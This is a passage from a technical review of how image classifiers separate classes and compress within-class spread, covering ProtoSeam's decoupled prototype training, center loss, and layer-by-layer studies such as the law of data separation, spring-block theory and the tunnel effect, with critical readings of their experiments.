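5. After each pass through the data, recompute the covariance of every class and raise ρ, which goes from 1 to 16 over the whole of training.

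Afterwards, Lampel and colleagues discard the prototypes and reconnect the two parts, so the finished network runs like any other. Recomputing the covariances increases the compute for each pass by about a third.

The table shows which parts of the network each term updates.

| Term | Extractor | Classifier | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the prototype | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classification of random points | No | Yes | Yes |
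| Push between prototypes | No | No | Yes |

The extractor and the classifier share no term, but the prototypes receive gradients from all three, so the decoupling is not total. To see how the classification loss still influences the extractor, hold the features and the classifier still and let a prototype settle. If classes are of equal size, its total gradient is zero when

s_c = μ_c − g_c/ρ − C·r_c,

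where g_c is the gradient of the classification loss for class c and r_c is the gradient of the sum of exponentials in the third term. The prototype settles slightly away from the class mean, in the direction that lowers those two losses, and the features then follow it.

For a linear classifier, g_c is the average of Wᵀ(p − e_c) over the random points, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. In ordinary training, the extractor receives a separate gradient of this form for each image, large for a misclassified image and close to zero for an easy one. ProtoSeam replaces these with one shared shift per class. The pull on an image still grows with its distance from the prototype, so it is strong for an image near a wrong class, but the direction of the pull doesn't depend on which wrong class is nearby.

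The push between prototypes probably causes most of the separation. With 100 classes and ρ = 16, a classification gradient of length 1 displaces a prototype by 0.06. A single neighbour displaces it by 0.50 at distance 3, and by about as much as the gradient does at distance 4. Lampel and colleagues report that without the push, the classes usually stay close together.

### Center loss

The pull term is older than ProtoSeam. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) added the same squared distance to cross-entropy and called it center loss. They moved each class's centre towards the average of its features in the current batch, so the classification loss had no direct effect on the centres, though its gradient still reached the extractor as usual.

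Center loss alone can't train a network, because the extractor can reduce it to zero by making every image's feature zero, which puts every class centre at zero too. Cross-entropy prevents this collapse by requiring the classes to have different features. In ProtoSeam, the extractor receives no cross-entropy gradient, so preventing the collapse depends on the prototypes staying apart.

Wen and colleagues trained on 700,000 photographs of 17,189 people. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy was 97.37% with cross-entropy alone and 99.28% with center loss added. A loss that directly compares pairs of images raised accuracy to 99.10%, but training took longer.

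The pull can do harm if it starts too early. *Learning Deep Convolutional Embeddings for Face Representation* (2017) describes training with cross-entropy first and adding center loss later, because features and centres mean little at the start. Lampel and colleagues also keep ρ low at first so that the classes separate before the pull tightens them.

### Six comparisons

Lampel and colleagues tested ProtoSeam on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On each dataset they trained a small residual network and a small vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another. The baseline is the ordinary network. The uncut control has ProtoSeam's architecture, including a layer that reduces the features to 32 numbers, but is trained end-to-end with cross-entropy alone. A second version of the control is also trained end-to-end but adds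 the pull and the push. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | Uncut control | Uncut, with pull and push | ProtoSeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | 94.91 | 95.16 | 95.36 | 95.46 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 89.43 | 90.05 | 91.61 | 91.42 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 76.76 | 75.47 | 78.30 | 78.34 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 65.91 | 66.58 | 71.06 | 70.53 |
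| TinyImageNet, residual | 63.18 | 59.11 | 65.10 | 65.60 |
| TinyImageNet, transformer | 46.96 | 47.93 | 51.72 | 53.87 |

ProtoSeam beat the baseline and the uncut control with every seed on all six pairs. Its largest gain over the baseline was 6.91 points, for the transformer on TinyImageNet. Its largest gain over the control was 6.49 points, for the residual network on the same dataset, but that control was 4.07 points worse than the baseline. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions hurt the residual networks when there were more than 32 classes, so the baseline is the fairer comparison for them.

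The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both ProtoSeam and the baseline, which makes the comparison stronger than many in this field. They chose the 32 dimensions and the final ρ of 16 partly by comparing test accuracy on CIFAR-100. This favours ProtoSeam, but probably only slightly, because accuracy had levelled off around those values.

On CIFAR, adding the pull and the push to end-to-end training (fourth column) did about as well as ProtoSeam, and slightly better for the transformers. The differences ranged from 0.10 points in ProtoSeam's favour to 0.53 against it, and on CIFAR-100 the transformer's accuracy varied by 1.83 points between seeds. On TinyImageNet, ProtoSeam was ahead by 2.15 points with the transformer and 0.50 with the other network, and every ProtoSeam seed beat every seed of end-to-end training with the added terms. But those terms alone accounted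 for 3.79 of the transformer's 5.94-point gain over the control.

The CIFAR results still give some support to decoupling. The extractor learned equally good features without receiving a classification gradient for any individual image, so that gradient seems unnecessary on these datasets, as long as the prototypes stay apart and the features follow them. But blocking it brought no benefit there either.

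The 2.15-point gain is harder to interpret because the two versions differ both in whether the gradient is blocked and in whether the classifier trains on random points or real features. Lampel and colleagues don't report a version that blocks the gradient but trains the classifier on real features, which would separate the two effects. They also don't test the pull without the push. They describe combining pull and push as new, although HUG had already combined a pull toward class vectors with a push between those vectors, without cross-entropy.

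### Noise and sampling

To test whether noise alone explains the gain, Lampel and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features of the uncut control. They used the residual network on CIFAR-100, with one run at each of eight noise levels. Test accuracy was 75.61% without noise and at best 75.93% with it, and it fell to 71.31% at the highest level. The network partly offset the noise by increasing the average length of its features from 18 to 99.

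This rules out simple noise as the source of the 2.87-point gain on that pair. However, the pull and the push account for nearly all of that gain. The same test would have been more useful on TinyImageNet with the transformer, where sampling or blocking did help.

The shape of the sampled clouds has little effect on accuracy. When the researchers gave every class the same round cloud, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction, accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point on five of the six pairs. On the sixth, CIFAR-10 with the transformer, it rose from 91.42% to 92.19%.

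Lampel and colleagues also prove that the classifier's loss on the random points it trains on differs from its loss on real features by at most a constant times the average distance between the two distributions. For cross-entropy with a linear classifier, the constant is √2 times the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. The distance has three sources: the features may not be Gaussian, their mean may differ from the prototype, and their covariance may differ from the estimate. Pulling features towards their prototypes reduces the first two. The bound explains why the classifier still works after reconnection, but not why it should beat one trained on real features.

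For that, they argue that sampling favours classifiers whose loss curves little around the prototypes. In the ideal case, where features are Gaussian and the prototypes and covariances are exact, the extra penalty compared with end-to-end training is approximately

(σ₀²/2) tr(WᵀH_cW),

where H_c = diag(p) − ppᵀ and σ₀² is a small amount that they add to every variance to keep the calculation stable. By default σ₀ is 10⁻⁶, which makes the factor in front about 5 × 10⁻¹³. At that setting, the penalty is far too small to explain the accuracy gains.

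A one-dimensional example in the paper shows the effect more clearly. Two classes have prototypes at −1 and 1, and the classifier computes z + a(z³ − z). Every value of a gives the right answer at both prototypes, so training on the prototypes alone doesn't determine a. The slope at each prototype is 1 + 2a. Training on samples drawn around the prototypes with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a ≈ −0.46 and a slope of about 0.08, so small errors in a feature hardly change the output. This makes the output more stable, but the resulting classifier was never more accurate than the plain one with a = 0, except by chance. The classifier in the real experiments was linear, so its output could not flatten around each prototype in this way.

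### The geometry after training

ProtoSeam did change the features. The table gives results for residual networks on the CIFAR-100 test images.

| Measure | Baseline | Uncut control | ProtoSeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| tr Σ_B / tr Σ_W | 1.17 | 1.27 | 3.71 |
| Distance to nearest class mean, relative to spread | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| Nearest-class-mean error (%) | 23.2 | 26.0 | 22.7 |

The first row means that the share of variance between classes rose from 54% in the baseline to 79%. Making the classes much tighter and better separated lowered the nearest-class-mean error by only half a point. Both ratios combine separation with spread, and Lampel and colleagues don't report them for the network that has the pull and the push but doesn't block the gradient, so the measurements don't show whether blocking the gradient changed either separation or spread.

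ProtoSeam was also slightly more accurate than the baseline on CIFAR-10 images degraded with blur, noise, simulated weather and similar effects. With the transformer, its accuracy was 76.20%, against 73.23% for the baseline. With the residual network, the figures were 79.58% and 78.61%, a gap smaller than the 1.22-point variation between ProtoSeam's seeds.

### ImageNet and classes with several clusters

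On full ImageNet, a 34-layer residual network reached about 73.2% accuracy with ordinary training and about 71.3% with the best ProtoSeam setting that Lampel and colleagues tried. They attribute the lower accuracy to classes that form more than one cluster. For example, the features for the class "hard disk" formed one cluster for disks built into computers and another for portable disks.

Suppose a class has two equal clusters at −3 and 3 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best single prototype is at 0, where the class has almost no images. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the whole class has a standard deviation of 3.04, so about 38% of the random points drawn from it would fall within 1.5 of the prototype, compared with about 0.1% of the real features. The classifier would learn to assign this region to the class, even if another class occupied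 it. The pull toward the prototype would also draw together two kinds of image that may look quite different.

Ordinary cross-entropy has no such requirement. A linear classifier can assign two distant clusters to the same class as long as both lie on the correct side of its boundaries. This is consistent with the large within-class spread that remains in ordinary ImageNet networks.

To test the explanation, Lampel and colleagues trained only on 294 classes that seemed to form a single cluster. ProtoSeam reached 86.64%, compared with 85.81% for the baseline and 85.43% for the control that left the gradient uncut. Its lead was consistent across three seeds, and they did not run a full search for its best settings.

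The class selection weakens this evidence. The paper chose classes using features from a ProtoSeam network already trained on ImageNet, so the subset favours classes that ProtoSeam had gathered into one cluster. For 150 training images per class, the paper measured the distance from each image's feature to the class mean. It excluded a class if the distances fell into two groups, with at least 15% of images in the smaller group and the group averages at least two standard deviations apart. This removed 706 of the 1,000 classes.

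Distances from the mean are a poor test for clusters. The two clusters in the example above are equally far from their mean, so the test would miss them. It would also exclude a class with one compact cluster and a loose scatter of difficult images. The subset may therefore consist of easier classes, and it has fewer than a third as many classes as the full dataset. A random set of 294 classes would have shown whether reducing the number of classes was enough to reverse the result. The learning rate is another possible cause of the ImageNet failure, because the researchers trained ProtoSeam with the values commonly used for the baseline.

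*SubFlow* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also divides ImageNet classes, but for training image generators. The generators are trained with squared error, for which the best single answer is an average weighted towards the most common kind of image in the class. *SubFlow* uses a pretrained vision model to divide each class into clusters and tells the generator which cluster to draw. This raised one generator's recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images it covers, from 43.45% to 48.84%. The clustering method always returns the number of clusters requested, so it can't show that a class naturally has several. But the higher recall suggests that a single average loses real differences within classes.

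An obvious remedy is to use several prototypes per class. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes a gradual move toward multiple prototypes, because a single one becomes a bottleneck when a class is varied. The 2017 face-recognition paper describes center loss as a simplified form of the earlier Magnet loss, with one cluster per class. Lampel and colleagues suggest modeling each class as a mixture of Gaussians, possibly with a more complex classifier.

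*The Fixed Sub-Center* (2022) lists three problems with using more prototypes per class: the centres of a class can end up almost on top of each other, the number of parameters grows with the number of centres, and dividing a class can make it less compact. Its method fixes the sub-centres to keep them diverse. *Generating Multi-Center Classifier via Conditional Gaussian Distribution* (2024) instead draws extra centres at random around a learned class centre during training and keeps only that centre afterwards.

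Using several prototypes per class also changes what counts as low spread. In the example, the class has a variance of 9.25, of which 9 lies between its two clusters and 0.25 within them. A loss with one prototype per class penalizes all of this variance, while a loss with two penalizes only the 0.25. The second loss would therefore leave a network with high within-class spread that still classified well.

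### Two older meanings of decoupling

Researchers also use "decoupled" for networks whose layers train separately. Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, blocked the gradient after every hidden layer and gave each layer two losses of its own. One was the cross-entropy of a small classifier attached to the layer. The other moved the cosine between each pair of images towards 1 if they were of the same class and towards −1/(C−1), the simplex value, if they were of different classes.

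With both losses, an eight-layer network had an error of 5.58% on CIFAR-10 and 24.1% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training gave 5.99% and 26.2%, and each local loss alone did worse. Nøkland and Eidnes ran each experiment once and chose the architectures and settings to suit the combined loss, so its small advantage is uncertain. But the networks clearly learned well without gradients passing between hidden layers.

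*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2018) trained layers one after another, each with a temporary classifier on top. An 11-layer network reached 67.6% on ImageNet, against 67.9% with end-to-end training. The temporary classifiers had to be fairly powerful, though. Another network reached 58.1% with linear classifiers and 69.7% with classifiers that had two hidden layers. Making the classes as linearly separable as possible at each layer was therefore poor preparation for later layers.

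These experiments test whether early layers need gradients from later ones. They don't test whether separation and spread can be trained independently, because each layer's loss rewards both. In ProtoSeam, by contrast, gradients pass through every extractor layer and stop only at the classifier.

The difference matters because local training has problems that a single cut near the output may avoid. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) says that a major limitation of local training is the loss of information that later layers need, which fits Sakamoto and Sato's results with block-by-block training. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a proof that, for restricted kinds of function, errors in early features can be corrected only by training those features jointly with later layers.

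In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) analyse the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer to tell correct examples from false ones. They argue that each layer has to adapt to changing features because the layers below it train at the same time, and that representations of different inputs become more alike in deeper layers. ProtoSeam's classifier also has to adapt to changing features, but only at one point in the network, and pushing the prototypes apart works against this kind of collapse.

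The other older practice splits training into two successive stages. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a whole network on imbalanced data, froze the extractor, and then trained a new classifier, sampling every class equally often. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. It rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for classes with fewer than 20 images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% for classes with more than 100.

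Freezing the extractor worked better than continuing to train it. When Kang and colleagues retrained the whole network in the second stage, accuracy was 46.3% at the usual learning rate and 48.8% at a tenth of it. They got 49.4% without any retraining by making the lengths of the class vectors more equal. The extractor had evidently learned useful features for rare classes, but the original classifier had used them poorly.

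That result concerns the classifier's boundaries rather than the two objectives. In the first stage, the full cross-entropy gradient trained the extractor, so separation and spread were coupled while it learned its features. In the second stage, the features were frozen, so neither quantity could change. Freezing can also leave the extractor and classifier poorly matched, and *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) notes this problem in earlier work. Its own method trains the classifier on artificial features for rare classes. ProtoSeam does something similar for every class, but while the extractor is still learning.

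## Separation and compression from layer to layer

ProtoSeam separates the two objectives at a single point near the output. Ordinary networks might already separate them inside the extractor, with some operations or layers moving the class means apart and others reducing the spread. Zarka and colleagues propose such a division and build a network based on it. Most studies of ordinary networks are less helpful here because they measure only the ratio of spread to separation through the layers, not each quantity on its own.

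### A rectifier that separates class means

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix F and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result u. Zarka and colleagues use the ReLU, max(u, 0), to separate classes. They require the rows of F to come in pairs of opposite sign, so every u produces two outputs, max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0). They also require F to be a tight frame, meaning that FᵀF is the identity, so F preserves lengths.

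Suppose class A has points at −1 and 1 on a line, and class B has points at −3 and 3. Both class means are zero, and no single threshold separates the classes. Leaving out a constant factor, the rectifiers turn A into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B into (3, 0) and (0, 3). The means are now (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and the two outputs sum to 1 for A and 3 for B, so a linear classifier can tell the classes apart. The rectifiers also separate the means of Gaussian classes that have mean zero and different widths, because each output has mean σ/√(2π), where σ is the standard deviation of the class.

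Zarka and colleagues prove that a layer that outputs both max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0) can't lower the Fisher ratio C⁻¹ tr(Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B) or raise the error of the best linear classifier. The proof requires only that the input can be recovered linearly from the output, which holds because max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u. Any linear classifier for the inputs therefore has an equivalent for the outputs. The result doesn't guarantee an improvement, or even that the class means move apart. For example, the layer moves two tight classes at −1 and 1 to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which reduces the distance between them from 2 to 1.41.

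The rectifier, which is supposed to separate classes, also reduces the spread within them. In the example with four points, the variance of class A falls from 1 to 0.5 and that of class B from 9 to 4.5. The squares of the two outputs add up to u², so the mean squared length of a class's points doesn't change. The class's variance therefore falls by exactly as much as the squared length of its mean grows.

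### A threshold that reduces spread

Zarka and colleagues compress classes with soft-thresholding, which replaces u with sign(u)·max(|u| − λ, 0). This moves each value towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 1, a class with values −0.6, 0 and 0.6 moves to 0, so its spread disappears and its mean stays at 0. A class with values 9.4, 10 and 10.6 moves to 8.4, 9 and 9.6, which shifts its mean by 1 but leaves its spread unchanged. Two classes at −0.6 and 0.6 would merge because both would move to 0.

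Thresholding therefore helps when each class has a few large coordinates that identify it and many small ones that mostly contain noise. The theorem makes this precise under the following assumptions:

- Each class is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, all with variance σ² in each of d directions.
- F is an orthogonal basis in which the coordinates of every cluster centre, sorted by size, shrink like r⁻ˢ with rank r, for some s > ½.
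- The threshold is λ = σ√(2 log d).

Before thresholding, the within-class spread tr Σ_W equals tr Σ_M + σ²d, where tr Σ_M comes from distances between clusters of the same class and σ²d is the noise variance. After thresholding, the spread is at most 2 tr Σ_M plus a term of order σ^(2−1/s) log d. The squared distance that each class mean moves is of the same order as that term. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the noise variance is 10 before thresholding, and the term that replaces it in the bound is about 0.7 times an unknown constant.

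The theorem doesn't guarantee that clusters within a class will merge, so a class like ImageNet's "hard disk" could keep both of its clusters. Zarka and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to prove how much the Fisher ratio rises. In their experiments they use a lower threshold, λ = 1.5σ, which still removes about 95% of the variance of a Gaussian coordinate with mean zero.

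The first tests of these operations used networks with one hidden layer and a learned frame. The thresholded rectifier in the table is max(u − λ, 0), which can both separate class means and reduce within-class spread.

| Operation | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 7.4 | 60.5 |
| Absolute value | 1.3 | 28.1 |
| Soft-thresholding | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| Thresholded rectifier | 1.3 | 26.5 |

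The absolute value, which is the sum of the two rectifier outputs, did about as well as soft-thresholding on MNIST but clearly better on CIFAR-10. Zarka and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centred, so the average images of different digits already look different. CIFAR-10 objects appear anywhere in the picture, and the average image of each class is nearly a uniform colour. This fits the idea that CIFAR-10 needs more separation, although thresholding alone removed over 40% of the errors there.

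### Fixed wavelets and learned mixing

For a deeper network, Zarka and colleagues used wavelets followed by rectifiers, instead of learning the filters that compare neighbouring pixels. Wavelets are short oscillating patterns that respond to edges of a given size and direction. The network learns only the final classifier and how to mix the resulting channels at each position. Layers of wavelets and rectifiers, meant to separate the classes, alternate with thresholding layers, meant to compress each class. The ImageNet figures count an image as wrong if the network's first choice is wrong.

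| Network | CIFAR-10 error (%) | ImageNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelets and rectifiers | 27.7 | 73.0 |
| With learned mixing | 12.8 | 42.3 |
| With learned mixing and soft-thresholding | 8.0 | 31.4 |
| With learned mixing and thresholded rectifiers | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| Residual network | 8.8 | 30.2 |

The abstract compares the wavelet network with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the residual network's CIFAR-10 figure in the table comes from a 20-layer version. The wavelet network has only 8 layers on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet, though on ImageNet it has 31.2 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18.

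Fixed wavelets didn't separate the classes well on their own. Learning to mix the channels more than halved the CIFAR-10 error, even without any thresholding. The mixing step is linear and can't raise the Fisher ratio by itself, but it determines the directions on which the next rectifiers act. Adding the thresholding layers removed about 40% of the remaining errors. These layers also add learned frames, and Zarka and colleagues don't report results for the same network with plain rectifiers in their place, so some of the gain may come from the extra layers.

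They also measured the Fisher ratio after each layer of the CIFAR-10 network with thresholded rectifiers. Odd layers are meant to separate the classes and even layers to compress.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The first separating layer multiplied the Fisher ratio by about six. The other three separating layers together slightly lowered it, while the four compressing layers multiplied it by 3.8. Because the ratio rises with either separation or compression, it can't confirm that separation comes first and compression produces the later increases, although it looks that way. The thresholded rectifiers in the even layers can also move class means apart. With pure soft-thresholding, the final ratio and the error were higher on both datasets.

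### Compression by linear layers

Ordinary networks can also reduce spread through their weight matrices, which don't have to preserve lengths and so can shrink the directions in which a class varies. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, split each layer into its parts to see which ones reduce the spread. Any weight matrix rotates its input, rescales it along each axis, and rotates it again. In networks that started from small weights, the first rotation and the rescaling, rather than the rectifier, accounted for most of the reduction in within-class spread.

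Beaglehole and colleagues also studied a network built without backpropagation. Each layer first applies a learned linear map that emphasises the directions to which a predictor is most sensitive, and then a random nonlinear map. The linear step produced all the reduction in spread, while the random nonlinear step increased the spread. So thresholding isn't always the source of compression. In Zarka and colleagues' network, the frames preserve lengths by design, so any reduction in spread has to come from the thresholds and the linear projections.

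Whether a linear layer appears to compress depends on the measure. Suppose two class means lie at −1 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and each class has a variance of 0.04 along that axis and 1 along the vertical one. Then tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B is 1.04. If a linear layer shrinks the vertical axis tenfold, this ratio falls to 0.05. The pseudoinverse measure tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), which depends only on the horizontal axis here, stays at 0.04.

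### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, applied the pseudoinverse measure to every layer of trained networks. With D_l for the value of tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) after layer l, and D_0 for the raw input, they found that

D_l ≈ ρˡ D_0,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each layer therefore removes about the same fraction of whatever relative spread remains.

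In a 20-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, ρ was 0.818. If D_0 is 100, the measure falls to 81.8 after one layer and 2.2 after 19, halving about every three and a half layers. Each step could come from an 18% fall in within-class variance, class means moving about 11% further apart, or a mixture of the two.

In nine fully connected networks, covering three depths and three optimisation methods, log D_l fell almost linearly with the layer number, with correlations from −0.997 to −1.000. But He and Su trained each network at five or seven learning rates and kept the run that fitted the law best. The networks were also small, with 100 units per layer and 1,000 training images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. A steadily falling curve can easily give a strong correlation even when it isn't a straight line, and one network that He and Su present as breaking the law still had a correlation of −0.971.

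The law usually failed without batch normalisation, and it didn't appear in the language model BERT. It was less clear in an 18-layer residual network and on test images. In shallower residual networks, He and Su recovered it by counting each block of two or three layers as one step. Where the law holds, it develops during training. Before training, D_l can rise from layer to layer. Early layers then improve faster, and later ones catch up. In the 20-layer network, the pattern was clear by epoch 100, but the final value of D kept falling until after epoch 400.

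He and Su argue that a network is more robust when every layer multiplies D by the same factor. Two layers with factors of 0.2 each give a product of 0.04, as do layers with factors of 0.05 and 0.8. Adding an error of 0.01 to every factor raises the product to 0.0441 for the equal factors and 0.0486 for the unequal ones. The argument assumes that errors are the same size in every layer, which He and Su admit is unlikely.

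### Layers that make no progress

Some networks start slowly. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured separation by comparing distances between individual images. They standardise the output of each unit, halve it, and compute

(average distance within classes − average distance between classes)/√p,

where p is the number of units in the layer. The result is about 0 if the labels are random, and it becomes more negative as the classes tighten or move apart. Like the ratios, it combines spread and separation.

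In fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers, the measure of class separation improved from the start on MNIST. It did not improve in the first two layers on FashionMNIST or the first five on CIFAR-10, where it sometimes got worse. On all three datasets, it then improved rapidly for about five layers before slowing or stopping. Schilling and colleagues suggest that harder data needs preparatory steps that temporarily mix the classes. On CIFAR-10, the measure only went from about −0.03 at the input to −0.1 at the end, so these networks never separated the classes well.

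Schilling and colleagues also trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that they all followed the same curve. The third layer separated the classes about equally well whether it was the last layer or had twelve more after it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks separate classes in equal steps across all their layers, since a deeper network could then take smaller steps. In He and Su's experiments, ρ did depend on depth. The two papers used different measures and training methods, and Schilling and colleagues didn't select networks for a particular curve.

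### A chain of springs and blocks

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, offer an explanation for these differences. They compute log(tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B) at each layer and define the layer's contribution as the decrease from the previous layer. In their mechanical model, the layers are a row of blocks on a rough surface, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. One end of the chain is fixed, and training pulls on the other. How far each spring stretches represents one layer's contribution.

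Friction on the blocks represents the effect of nonlinear layers on the gradients, and random shaking represents noise in training. If x_l is the position of block l and k is the stiffness of the springs, the force on the block is

k(x_{l+1} − 2x_l + x_{l−1}) + noise.

The block stays still if this force is smaller than the friction. Otherwise it moves at a speed proportional to the force minus the friction. Friction can differ between forward movement (towards the pull) and backward movement.

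Without friction, all springs stretch equally. With forward friction f and no noise, each spring stretches by f/k more than the one before it, because friction on each block offsets part of the pull. With strong noise, the difference becomes (f − b)/(2k), where b is the backward friction. The table gives the results for four springs with k = 1 and a total stretch of 10.

| Condition | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 |
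|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| f = 1, no noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f = 1, b = 1, strong noise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| f = 1, b = 2, strong noise | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The equal steps of He and Su would then require a balance between nonlinearity and noise. With too little noise, most of the separation happens in the later layers, and with too much, it happens in the early layers. The second case requires more backward than forward friction. Shi and colleagues justify this requirement by arguing that noise builds up as signals pass forward, so the deepest layers have the noisiest gradients.

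The experiments testing this prediction used networks with seven hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 2,560 MNIST images, and averaged ten runs for each setting. They varied the nonlinearity by changing how strongly the units pass on negative values, and varied the noise by corrupting the labels and images, or by changing the learning rate, the batch size or the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). All four sources of noise shifted class separation from later layers to earlier ones, as the model predicts.

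Test accuracy was usually highest when the layers contributed equally. In one set of runs, with one network per learning rate, accuracy was highest (92.52%) at a rate of 0.001, where the contributions were most even. It was 91.93% at 0.0001, where later layers contributed more, and 89.99% at 0.01, where early layers contributed more. In an already trained convolutional network, adding 5% dropout evened out the contributions and raised accuracy, but raising dropout to 30% undid the benefit. But when the researchers varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, later layers contributed slightly more in the best networks, and with larger training sets the curves often became wavy.

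Shi and colleagues chose the model's friction and noise so that its curves would resemble those of real networks. They didn't derive either from the networks' weights, so the model describes the pattern better than it explains it. The model also represents a layer that tightens classes and a layer that moves them apart in the same way, as a stretched spring, because each spring has only one length.

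They also found that the trace ratio and He and Su's pseudoinverse measure gave similar curves for networks with rectifiers, but that in purely linear networks the pseudoinverse measure did not show the differences between layers. This may be because the pseudoinverse measure can stay the same while the spread shrinks, as in the example of the shrinking vertical axis.

### Compression and discrimination in linear networks

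Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, use two measures for each layer:

R_l = tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B,

A_l = 1 − (the largest cosine between two class means).

R_l is called compression and A_l is called discrimination. A_l depends only on the angles between class means, so tightening a class around its mean doesn't change it. R_l doesn't measure compression alone, because it also falls when the class means move apart.

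Their theorem covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L matrices in turn with no nonlinear functions between them. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but its intermediate layers can still arrange the data in different ways. Wang and colleagues assume the following:

- The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training images, and they all have length close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other.
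- The network fits the labels exactly, using the smallest possible overall matrix.
- Neighbouring layers have matching strengths, and each layer multiplies most directions by about the same small number ε.

Under these conditions, R_{l+1}/R_l is about ε²/n^(1/L), up to constant factors, where n is the number of images per class. With ε = 0.3, ten images per class and six layers, each layer reduces R to about 6% of its previous value. A single matrix in each layer multiplies the variance between classes by n^(1/L), or about 1.47, and most of the variance within classes by ε², or 0.09, so most of the improvement comes from compression.

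The theorem gives only a lower bound on discrimination, A_l, and this bound rises linearly from layer to layer. A_l itself could stay constant or even fall, as long as it remains above the bound. The assumptions also leave little room for discrimination to increase, because nearly perpendicular inputs have nearly perpendicular class means. With ten classes, even the least perpendicular inputs that the theorem allows have class means with cosines of at most 0.026, so A_0 is already at least 0.97. For those inputs the bound is negative, so it doesn't restrict A_l, which can never be negative.

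In experiments with 30 artificial inputs in three classes, R_l fell geometrically and A_l rose roughly linearly with depth, in both linear networks and networks with rectifiers. Wang and colleagues also trained two seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with rectifiers throughout and one whose last four layers were linear. R_l fell and A_l rose with depth in both. This supports Beaglehole and colleagues' finding that late layers don't need nonlinear functions to compress classes.

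The linear rise in A_l may depend on how training starts. Most of the experiments used orthogonal starting matrices, which keep the layers balanced. In a linear network with ordinary random starting weights, R_l still fell at a roughly constant rate. The text reports an approximately linear increase in A_l for this network, but according to the caption of the same plot, the pattern disappears. If the caption is right, classes can tighten steadily from layer to layer without a matching change in the angles between them, which would be better evidence for two processes than the theorem is.

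*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that within-class spread collapses in networks that end in at least two linear layers, if the training error is low and those layers are approximately balanced. The earlier layers can be nonlinear. These conditions are weaker than those in the original 2023 version of the paper it follows up.

### Early and late layers

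Separation and compression could also happen at different depths. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer and compared its accuracy with the full network's. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier on the seventh layer reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel, which compresses the data into fewer dimensions. In a 34-layer residual network, the tunnel began at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 on CIFAR-100.

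Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel, which agrees with the common curve that Schilling and colleagues found. The late layers still matter, because accuracy dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values. In a similar case, Shi and colleagues found that layers 14 to 18 of a 20-layer network didn't improve separation. They cut the network after layer 13 and trained a new linear classifier there, and the shortened network reached 89.6% accuracy on MNIST.

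Masarczyk and colleagues measured within-class spread and the distances between class means separately in the VGG network. Inside the tunnel, the classes tightened while their means moved farther apart, so the split between extractor and tunnel is not separation followed by compression. High accuracy in an early layer doesn't mean that the class means have finished moving apart, because a linear classifier can work well on classes that are still widely scattered.

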